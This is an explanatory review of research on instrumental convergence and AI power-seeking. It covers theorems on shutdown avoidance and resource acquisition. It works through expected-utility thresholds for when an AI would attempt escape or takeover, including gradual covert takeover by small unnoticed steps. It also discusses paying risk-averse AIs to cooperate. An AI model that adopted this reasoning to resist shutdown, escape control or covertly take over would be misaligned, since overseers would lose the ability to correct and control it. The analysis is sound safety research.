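Tarsney calls an agent with a single bad outcome "easy to please". It prefers A, which lets it remove that outcome and leaves no chance of failure. He calls an agent with a single good outcome "hard to please", and it prefers B. One way of drawing agents might almost always produce agents very close to the easy-to-please kind, and another might almost always produce agents very close to the hard-to-please kind, yet both can meet all three of his conditions. Whether a complete ranking puts A first, B first or the two level, its prediction is wrong for at least one of these ways of drawing agents.

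Tarsney mentions a natural measure of power, which is the highest probability that the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. Options A and B both score about 0.65, so they offer equal power on this measure, but easy-to-please agents choose A and hard-to-please agents choose B.

Both agents choose the option that lowers their chance of failure the most. One needs protection from a single disaster, while the other needs a higher chance of a rare success. An observer might therefore be sure that an agent has reason to gain some capability but be unable to say which one without knowing something about its goal.

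### Gallow's even odds

Gallow asks a similar question about Sia, the agent in his milk example, but describes the outcomes in more detail. He distinguishes small-world from grand-world decisions. The terms come from Leonard Savage, who, according to Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds*, called a world small if you can always look before you leap. Gallow uses them more narrowly. In a small-world decision, different acts can lead to the same outcome, as when only the water level counts and the broom can fill the cauldron with either of two pails. In a grand-world decision, the description of each outcome includes which act the agent chose, so two acts never lead to the same outcome, and the agent may care about the difference.

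Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi and could take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, we should not assume it wouldn't mind the break.

He makes three main assumptions about the random draw. Every possible world, a full description of how things might turn out, has the same expected utility, μ. Each world's utility is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it. The utilities of different worlds are also independent, so knowing how much Sia values one world doesn't help predict how much she values the others.

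His Proposition 3 states that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If P_A(W) is the probability of world W given act A, and D(W) is its utility, then

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) × D(W).

Every utility function has a mirror image, which puts each world as far below μ as the original puts it above. Swapping the two reverses the sign of this sum, so if Sia prefers A under the original, it prefers B under the mirror image. The draw is equally likely to produce either function, so Sia is equally likely to prefer A or B. This holds however different the acts are, and in small-world decisions too. If Sia makes a single choice between seizing a power station and counting sheep, with no later choices, it is equally likely to prefer either.

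With three or more acts, some can be likelier choices than others. Gallow's Proposition 4 assumes that the utilities all come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In a grand-world decision, the probability that Sia chooses A then increases with the norm of A's probabilities,

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The norm is 1 for an act certain to lead to one world, about 0.71 for an act that might lead to either of two equally likely worlds, and 0.5 for four. Gallow says that an act with a higher norm "leaves less up to chance". The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages of independent draws tend to lie close to the middle. A certain act depends on a single draw, so it is more likely to be the best act available, and also more likely to be the worst.

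Suppose Sia can choose between one act with a certain result and two that might each lead to any of millions of worlds. Both uncertain acts have expected utilities very close to μ. The certain act is therefore best about half the time, when its world's utility is above μ, and each uncertain act is best about a quarter of the time.

The uncertain acts' share is very close to the lowest possible for a choice among three. Proposition 5 states that in a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 1/4 for three acts and 1/8 for four. An act has an even chance of beating each of its n−1 rivals. If it has beaten some of them, it is probably a good act, so its chance of beating the rest is at least even. Multiplying the n−1 even chances therefore gives this minimum.

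### Later choices and stable desires

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes several choices in a row. He considers two views of how a rational agent does this. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, while a sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that. The two can behave very differently. In one of Gallow's cases, a sophisticated agent that follows evidential decision theory gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning something, because it expects the knowledge would lead it to abandon the best plan.

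Resolute and sophisticated agents are both biased toward acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. Nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so if the prizes' utilities are drawn from the same normal distribution, a resolute Sia waits on the first day nine times out of ten. A sophisticated Sia does too, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

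A similar comparison favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. Even if Sia also cares about the change itself, keeping its desires gives it the better of two random utilities, while changing them gives it only one. If the utilities come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he doesn't think it holds in every decision.

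Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This is an objection to calling the change of goals irrational, but it doesn't alter the calculation for an expected-utility maximiser, which uses its present utility function to evaluate everything that would follow from the change, including what its later self would do.

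A bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, a resolute Sia with random desires will probably play. This happens because surviving one round and surviving two count as different worlds, each with its own random utility. If Sia cared only about whether it ended up alive or dead, it would play only if it preferred to be dead, so it would be as likely to play as not.

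Gallow finds no general bias toward resources, technology or self-improvement. Sia can't easily predict what it will choose once it has become more intelligent, or what new technology will lead to, so these acts may leave more to chance than the alternatives. These acts also don't always bring more choices. Eliminating people who might interfere could leave Sia with fewer decisions to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. Gallow adds that a bias toward an act doesn't make the act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

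One reader of Gallow's draft argued that most agents with random goals would improve their technology early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that one bias favours plans to seek power, because there are more of them, while another counts against them, because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. The reader then objected that even odds between two complete plans do not settle which first step is more likely to be best. In the game with ten prizes, any two plans have even odds, but waiting is the best first step nine times out of ten. Improving one's technology might be like waiting, if most of the best plans begin that way. To remove both biases, the reader described a case in which the agent knows exactly what each action will do, and technology adds no new actions but makes the effect of each one ten times larger. The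 result depends on whether similar worlds have similar utilities. If they do, the best worlds may be too far away to reach in time through small changes, and an agent that can make larger changes will do better. If the utilities are independent, as Gallow assumes, moving toward a good world brings no benefit until the agent arrives, and only the number of plans matters. Other readers thought independence very unrealistic, since someone who wants a quart of milk will value getting it at 9.00 about as much as getting it at 9.01.

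### Why the two analyses differ

The share of brooms that choose the workshop over staying put depends heavily on how the outcomes are described. If only the water level counts, every broom with a preference goes to the workshop. In a grand-world version, a cauldron filled in the workshop and one filled elsewhere are different worlds with unrelated utilities. If these utilities all come from the same normal distribution, only about 60 per cent of sophisticated brooms go to the workshop. The extra choice still attracts brooms, but many happen to dislike the workshop or the worlds it leads to.

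Tarsney's first two propositions don't apply to grand-world decisions, where two acts share no outcomes and so can't offer the same lotteries. He accepts that an agent facing such decisions might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, so no goal would be absolutely convergent for these agents. But an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney thinks these agents might still choose power more often than not.

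Gallow's draw is more restrictive than Tarsney's in another respect. The mirror image of an easy-to-please agent is a hard-to-please one, so Gallow's assumptions make the two equally common. An agent that cares only about the four outcomes prefers option B when the midpoint between its best and worst utilities is above the average of all four, and option A when the midpoint is below. Mirroring the agent turns one case into the other, so a random agent is equally likely to prefer either option. Tarsney leaves open which kind of agent is more common, and so can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

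The two analyses also treat the chance of failure differently. Suppose a bigger pail would raise the chance of a full cauldron from 0.1 to 0.5. A broom that wants the cauldron full gains a great deal from the pail, but on Gallow's measure the pail leaves more to chance, because the norm falls from 0.91 to 0.71. Raising the chance of a full cauldron from 0.90 to 0.99 would instead raise the norm from 0.91 to 0.99. The norm must be the same for near-certain failure as for near-certain success, because an observer who doesn't know the broom's goal can't tell which outcome counts as failure.

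In Tarsney's stronger positions, the agent can make whichever outcomes it wants more likely. His results therefore support the idea that agents with many different goals have reason to lower their chance of failure by gaining capability, provided that they care about outcomes and lose few other options by doing so. Gallow's results show how much weaker this prediction becomes if agents may care just as much about how they achieve those outcomes.

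How many options a resource would open or close depends on the agent's surroundings. Neither author models these surroundings in detail, but in their 2021 theorems, Alexander Turner and colleagues count the states an agent can still reach after each action.

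## How many goals favour capability: results from model environments

Several researchers have built simple model worlds, with fixed rules for what each action does, and proved how an agent would behave in them. The earliest proofs are about an agent that doesn't care about some part of its world. Later proofs are about how many possible goals would lead an agent to keep its options open.

### A universe divided into regions

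*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe made up of separate regions, each in some state. The agent acts in every region at each step and divides a stock of resources among them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

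Besides materials, resources include technologies that let the agent turn some things into others and spaceships that let it act in regions it couldn't reach before.

Suppose the broom's universe is the cauldron room and a forest. The broom is indifferent to the forest, meaning that it assigns the same utility to every state of the forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that gives back the resources it borrows and yields something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy at first but later repays it. For the broom, cutting wood with an axe it isn't using elsewhere would be a cheap lunch.

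If a cheap lunch needs only resources that would otherwise lie idle, at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region. This shows only that taking them doesn't lower the agent's utility. If the wood would also let the broom get a better result in the cauldron room than it otherwise could, every best plan takes resources from the forest. This can hold even if the broom cares mildly about the forest. For example, if the forest's best and worst states differ by 0.02 in utility, and the wood would add 0.09 in the cauldron room, the broom still takes the wood.

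A toy example illustrates how thorough such an agent would be. Every region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to maximise the number of 1s, giving some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, it burns every bit there except perhaps one, as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits. If it gives the region some weight, it still burns or converts every 0 there except perhaps one, and the region's 1s survive only if they are worth more to the agent than the energy would be elsewhere. People who wanted their region to keep a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it whether or not the agent gave the region any weight.

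An agent leaves a region alone if it cares enough about the region's present state, or if taking the region's resources would use up more than they are worth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the second condition would stop a very powerful agent from taking the Earth's resources. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other biomass store roughly 100 million. Richer supplies in the asteroid belt would not protect the Earth, since the agent could take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect such an agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

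The model makes taking resources easier than it often is. The agent acts in every region at once, so cutting wood never takes time away from pouring water. Only the final state counts, so the model can't represent an agent that wants to fetch milk quickly. Tarsney argues that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence, and indifference to a region is one such assumption. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what an indifferent agent would do, but not how many agents would be indifferent. Practically none would be under Gallow's random draw, although many might care too little about the forest to spare it.

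### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues count goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The reward function, which sets the reward for each state, represents the agent's goal. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

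In the main example, the agent starts in a hallway and can shut down, enter the room on the left or enter the room on the right. Shutting down is permanent, and an agent that enters a room can't return to the hallway. Each room has a doorway and two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner for as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one corner; it can visit the other, but must go back at the next step.

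The authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state s onward, R(s) is the reward in s, and E is an average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

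Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. One such number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. The table shows the resulting POWER.

| Agent's position | What it can do | POWER | POWER when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing else | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room, in the corner where it can stay | Stay, or visit the other corner every second step | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
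| Right room, in either corner | Stay, or move to the other corner and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

In the left-hand room, the agent gets the better corner on every odd step, for an average of 2/3. On every even step it is back where it started, for an average of 1/2.

### Copies, permutations and "most"

These figures depend on the distribution from which we draw the rewards. If the only goal an agent could have were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold across a wider range of distributions.

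An option is a record of how often the agent would visit each state under a given policy, with later visits counting for less. One state's options contain a copy of another's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns all of the second state's options into options of the first, much as in Tarsney's permuted inclusion. For example, from the left-hand corner where it can stay, the agent can stay put or go back and forth. If we swap the labels of the left and right corners, these become staying put and going back and forth on the right. In the right-hand room, the agent can also cross over and stay in the other corner, which it can't do on the left.

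Here, "most" is defined by rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements agree with the comparison as go against it. Ties don't count either way. "Most" can therefore mean only half, though the paper also gives conditions under which the rearrangements in favour must sometimes outnumber those against.

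With these definitions, they prove two central results:

- **More options, more POWER.** If the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, then it has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If the options after one action contain a copy of those after another, and the agent can reach the places involved only by taking one of these actions, then the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

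Both results favour the right-hand room over the left. Suppose some arrangement of rewards makes it better to go left. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, state by state, it becomes better to go right, because the right-hand room offers everything the left-hand one did. The swap turns different arrangements that favour left into different arrangements that favour right, so going left can't be better under more arrangements than going right.

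Shutting down is harder to compare with entering a room, because the agent has to pass through a doorway before it reaches a corner. The doorway makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. This agent shuts down only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than each of the three other places where it could stay for good, one on the left and two on the right. If no two rewards are equal, the shutdown state has the highest of the four in a quarter of the arrangements, so at most a quarter favour shutdown. With thousands of places to settle, as in many video games, the share would be tiny.

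Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Gaining power can also require a longer route. In another of their examples, one route gives access to three possible endpoints and a more direct route gives access to only two of them. With independent uniform rewards, the first route leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But the direct route is best two thirds of the time, because the agent usually wants one of the two endpoints it reaches. The example supports Gallow's point that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing.

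The theorems require exact copies, which irregular chance events can easily spoil. They also assume that the world is finite, that the agent can observe it completely, and that the agent finds the best policy.

### Agents that do not choose the best option

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents choose optimally. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a maximiser goes right in four of them. A player that always chose the worst outcome would also go right in four, because the worst outcome is a fruit in four of the six assignments.

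Both players tend to survive because changing their utilities redirects their choices. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, n rearrangements of its utilities, or of whatever else determines its choices, make it favour B. The rearranged versions must all be different. At least n times as many arrangements then favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

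The result covers any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A. This includes agents that choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes, agents that sample a few options and take the best, and satisficers, which accept any option whose value meets a threshold. Suppose a satisficer picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 3. In two of the six arrangements, the ghost has a utility of 0, so the player always survives. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit both meet the threshold, so the player has an even chance of dying. Averaged over all six arrangements, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser.

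The theorem doesn't apply to a player that goes left whatever its utilities are, and it doesn't mean that random behaviour leads to power. Someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination has to stay on the road, while someone who turns the steering wheel at random soon leaves it.

Turner and Tadepalli use another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, to explain why weak agents may show no sign of these tendencies. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't train a player to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could redirect it to the rooms beyond. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore much more of the game. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. On this view, an agent's failure to resist shutdown today may only mean that it can't find a way to.

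### Agents shaped by training

Training rules out many of the goals that these theorems count. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine the goals that remain.

The training-compatible goal set consists of all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to run to the end might have been after either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

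Krakovna and Kramar imagine that the trained agent reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. They treat shutdown as a final state that gives its reward only once. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5, while a room that the agent can keep revisiting gives 1 per visit, for a discounted total of 3. The agent then shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, the room's total becomes 15 and shutdown gives only 1, so the agent carries on. Neither state appeared in training, so the agent would have behaved the same way during training under both goals.

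If there are n rooms like this, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine rooms, that is at least 90 per cent. More rooms qualify as γ approaches 1, because the agent gives more weight to later visits.

The authors list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and each compatible goal is equally likely.
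- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient enough for repeated visits to count.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which means that training has no direct influence on the rewards that matter in the new situation, so we can swap them freely. A real agent might learn something in training that carries over, such as a general aversion to resisting its operators. The assumption about negative rewards also favours avoiding shutdown. If every state the agent could visit had a negative reward and shutdown had a reward of zero, the agent would shut down at once.

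### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad objects that we may learn little about an agent from what holds for most permutations of its rewards. His example is an agent in the two-room world with rewards (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The shutdown state has a reward of 3, the left corners 2 each, the right corners 1 each, and the hallway and doorways 0. The table shows this agent's rewards and two of Thorstad's permutations of them.

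| Shutdown state | Left corners | Right corners | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Go right |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Go left |

For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is the only best choice in about 19 per cent of all arrangements of these eight rewards. One of the rooms is better than shutdown in about 72 per cent, and the rest are ties. But the original agent has the first set of rewards, so it shuts down.

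Thorstad suggests that the theorems are meant to be about similar agents. If the agent could easily have ended up with any of the other arrangements of its values, we were lucky to get one that shuts down, and we should expect many others to resist. He doubts that the agent could easily have ended up with them. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values produces an agent that prefers robbing her, but doesn't show that he could easily have become that agent. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit a crime. He argues that a capable agent with reasonable training could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

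Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that "most" gives every arrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

A related objection arose in an online discussion of the theorems. One participant suggested that they would still roughly hold if simpler goals were more likely, because a rearranged goal takes only a little longer to describe than the original. Another replied that the description must also specify which rearrangement was used, and that singling out one of a million takes about 20 binary digits. If each extra digit halves a goal's probability, each rearranged goal is about a millionth as likely as the original. The million together are then no more likely than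 the one goal they came from, and having to describe the environment makes them less likely still. The first participant withdrew the claim, though power-seeking goals could still be more common for other reasons.

Thorstad's example about the old lady relies on an upbringing that taught him about robbery. Krakovna and Kramar's argument provides a reply for cases where training has taught an agent nothing about the choice it faces. In those cases, as CoinRun shows, good behaviour in training doesn't tell us which of the goals compatible with that training the agent has. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and argues that training could reinforce the wrong goals. An agent with the wrong goals might behave well because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the wrong goals that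 led it to behave well.

These replies show that good training results can't rule out dangerous goals, but not that such goals are likely. Krakovna and Kramar get their high percentage by assuming that all compatible goals are equally likely. Thorstad disputes that assumption and expects his criticism to extend to their theorem. He also argues that misplaced goals become rarer as agents grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments. A modest chance of a dangerous goal could still matter a great deal, but estimating that chance requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

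Turner has raised a different doubt about his own theorems. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that a trained agent doesn't necessarily try to maximise the reward function used in training. Rewards adjust the agent's internal workings during training, and in new situations the agent may not aim at reward at all. In 2023 Turner described one extension of the 2021 results as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treated rewards as goals and agents as optimal. He thought the 2022 results had a better chance of applying to real training, since they concern how an agent's behaviour changes when its developers change the rewards. But those results count all the rewards developers could choose, while the behaviour of real agents depends on the few that developers do choose.

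## What a bounded utility function changes

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a better outcome to aim for. One way to make it less ambitious is to bound its utility function, which means setting a highest and a lowest value for the utility of any outcome. An agent with a bounded utility function still has reason to gain capability, and Tarsney's results already assume bounded utilities. But the bound can change the risks the agent will take to gain it.

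Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the agent's choices, so the height of the bound makes no difference, and we can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The agent's reason to seek more capability depends on how close to 1 it can get by modest means.

### Three shapes

Bounded utility functions can have very different shapes. Suppose three agents care only about n, the number of paperclips that exist.

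- **All-or-nothing.** The utility is 1 if there are at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise.
- **Linear up to a cap.** The utility is n/100 until n reaches 100, and 1 from then on.
- **A curve that never reaches its limit.** The utility is 1 − exp(−n/N), where exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and N sets how quickly the curve flattens. Here N is 100.

| Paperclips | All-or-nothing | Linear up to a cap | Curve |
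|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.99995 |

If 100 paperclips are certain to exist, the first two agents gain nothing from another paperclip. The third always gains something from one more, although each paperclip is worth about 1 per cent less to it than the one before.

The agents also differ in how they gamble. Suppose each can choose between a certain 50 paperclips and a gamble that yields 100 with probability q and otherwise none. The all-or-nothing agent gambles however small q is, because 50 paperclips are worth no more to it than none. The linear agent gambles if q is above 0.5, and the agent with the curved utility function gambles only if q is above about 0.62. A bounded agent can therefore be reckless if partial success is worth nothing to it and it has no safe way to succeed completely.

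### The remaining chance of failure

In an example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI has a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but like the broom, the AI prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it will paint more cars if that makes it slightly more likely that at least one is pink.

The article also gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use up all the energy in the universe: the agent could always get a better prospect by spending one more erg, a very small unit of energy. No plan that leaves an erg unspent can be the best, because spending that erg would improve it.

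An agent with a bounded utility function can meet this condition because its chance of success can keep rising without ever reaching 1. It might go from 0.9 to 0.99, then to 0.999 and so on. Further improvement is always possible, even though all the improvements after 0.9 add up to no more than 0.1.

However, the condition is demanding, because it fails as soon as spending another erg does more harm than good by the agent's own standards, for instance because the extra machinery might scratch the car. A bound makes early failure more likely, since an agent near its bound has little left to gain, while an agent with no upper bound may always have some larger possible gain that would justify the same loss.

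The agent with the curve can raise its expected utility either by making more paperclips or by protecting those it has. Suppose it has 1,000 paperclips, with a 0.999 chance of keeping them all and a 0.001 chance of losing them all. Doubling its paperclips would add less than 0.00005 to its expected utility. Raising the chance of keeping them to 0.9999 would add about 0.0009, roughly 20 times as much. An agent close to its bound therefore has more reason to seek security than growth, though it may still want more resources if they make it more secure.

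### Gambling for more

Suppose an agent could make a bid for vast resources. The bid succeeds with probability q, and otherwise ruins everything the agent cares about, leaving it with a utility of 0. If its present plan has an expected utility of u0 and a successful bid would bring u1, then by the earlier rule for risky attempts it makes the bid only if

q > u0/u1.

| Agent | Present plan | Successful bid | Makes the bid if q is above |
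|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded and well served | Utility of 0.99 | Utility of 1 | 0.99 |
| Bounded and badly served | Utility of 0.05 | Utility of 1 | 0.05 |
| Linear with no cap | A million paperclips | A trillion paperclips | One in a million |

For the linear agent, a larger prize always justifies a smaller chance of winning it. A quadrillion paperclips would lower its threshold to one in a billion. For the bounded agents, no prize can have a utility above 1, so q must exceed u0 however large the prize is.

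A bounded utility function therefore does little to restrain an agent whose goals are poorly satisfied. The second agent, for example, would accept a 94 per cent chance of ruin.

An agent's choice between a small, certain share of resources and a gamble on far more depends on where its utility function levels off. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon considered AIs that want copies of a particular genome, with utility rising in proportion to the number of copies up to a cap of n. If a trillionth of the universe has room for n copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of the whole universe. If n copies would fill the universe, it prefers the gamble, which has 100 billion times the expected utility.

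If n is far larger still, even the whole universe brings the AI only a tiny fraction of the way to its cap. The AI might then risk everything on a minute chance that undiscovered physics would give it vastly more resources. Its bounded utility function behaves like an unbounded one over the outcomes possible in the known universe.

A bound also does not discourage acquisition that is easy and safe. If an agent with an expected utility of 0.99 could take an unused asteroid without any danger, and doing so would raise its expected utility to 0.991, it would take the asteroid. It would also seize power from people if it had a 0.999 chance of success and success had a utility of 1. Greater ability may make such a plan more likely to succeed, but it may also make the agent's modest plan more reliable. The danger grows only if q, the chance of seizing power successfully, rises past u0/u1, the modest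 plan's expected utility divided by the utility of a successful seizure.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

Some recent proposals aim to serve an AI's goals well. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar or hour of computing time is worth less to them than the last. If such a system turned out to have unintended goals, its developers could pay it to cooperate instead of rebelling, and it could spend the money on those goals, subject to safety checks.

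Their preferred utility function is the curve from the table, applied to wealth:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. In their main example α is 0.01, which corresponds to an N of $100. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that the developers will pay the x dollars they have promised. Even if a successful rebellion would bring unlimited wealth, the AI cooperates as long as

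0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

An offer of $394 is enough, which comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted the developers completely.

Economists call this pattern constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose the AI has wealth w that it will keep whatever it does, and a gamble would add x. Its utility will then fall short of 1 by exp(−αw) × exp(−αx). The factor exp(−αw) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best. Giving the AI more of this wealth therefore doesn't make it bolder. Wealth that it would lose in a failed rebellion makes it more cautious.

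The developers wouldn't need to hit an exact value of α. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment needed would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for a very capable system. But if α were too large, the AI would be so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

Alex Mallen makes a related proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026). An AI might have picked up unintended wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores on its tasks. Developers could find out what the AI wants and provide it, unless they catch the AI undermining their control. Mallen compares these wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they could not eat otherwise, so stable societies give people honest ways to get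 food.

Mallen suggests giving the AI enough that it would be indifferent between cooperating and, say, a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever it most wants among the things that are easy to provide. If it has no other unintended wants, it should then attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their word. If it is 90 per cent confident that they will, the threshold is about 0.89.

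Finding out what an AI wants may be difficult. Mallen offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a donation to charity and a gamble on whatever easily provided reward it wanted most. In one trial it reluctantly chose the donation, and in another it chose neither. It generally denied having preferences of its own, but Mallen was unsure how much to believe this, because a model might expect developers to disapprove of such preferences.

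### How secure is the present?

Both proposals depend on the AI's own estimates of q and u0. An AI that is overconfident about a takeover may attempt one that is very likely to fail, and an AI that distrusts its developers may think it has little to lose. People who judge u0 by their promises to the AI may therefore overestimate its caution.

Wei Dai raised a further problem in the online discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, a summary of Thornley and MacAskill's proposal. The developers are a continuing risk to the AI, because it could lose everything through human error, institutional decay or a change in politics. Over time, this risk may exceed the one-time risk of being caught trying to escape.

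For example, suppose the AI wants to keep what it has for 50 years, and each year under the developers brings a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. If it stays, its chance of keeping everything is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. If a successful escape would make it safe for good, it should attempt one that has a 70 per cent chance of success. Counting only one year's risk would suggest that it needs a 99 per cent chance.

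Thornley replied that an AI with the recommended utility function cares mainly about its next $400 or so. If the developers pay it $10 a day, it will probably receive that sum before any disaster, whereas an escape attempt would put the money at risk immediately. This is a good answer if the AI can spend each payment on something lasting, such as paperclips that nobody will destroy. It is weaker if the AI's goal requires something to stay unchanged for a long time, because the yearly risks then add up regardless of how much the AI has already received.

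Another commenter pointed out that an AI may expect other powerful AIs to appear at about the same time, which would make waiting dangerous too. For example, the broom would have more reason to seize the well if it expected another broom to drain it.

### Small steps and delayed attempts

An AI might take over without making a single large gamble. Elliot Callender, another commenter, suggested that it could gradually shift people's values, or combine many small actions that nobody would notice individually. The risks of each step still accumulate. If a plan has 1,000 steps, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the agent has only about a 90 per cent chance of getting through them all, so an agent at 0.99 should refuse. With a one-in-a-million risk at each step, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent, and the agent should go ahead if completing the plan would bring it close to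 its bound.

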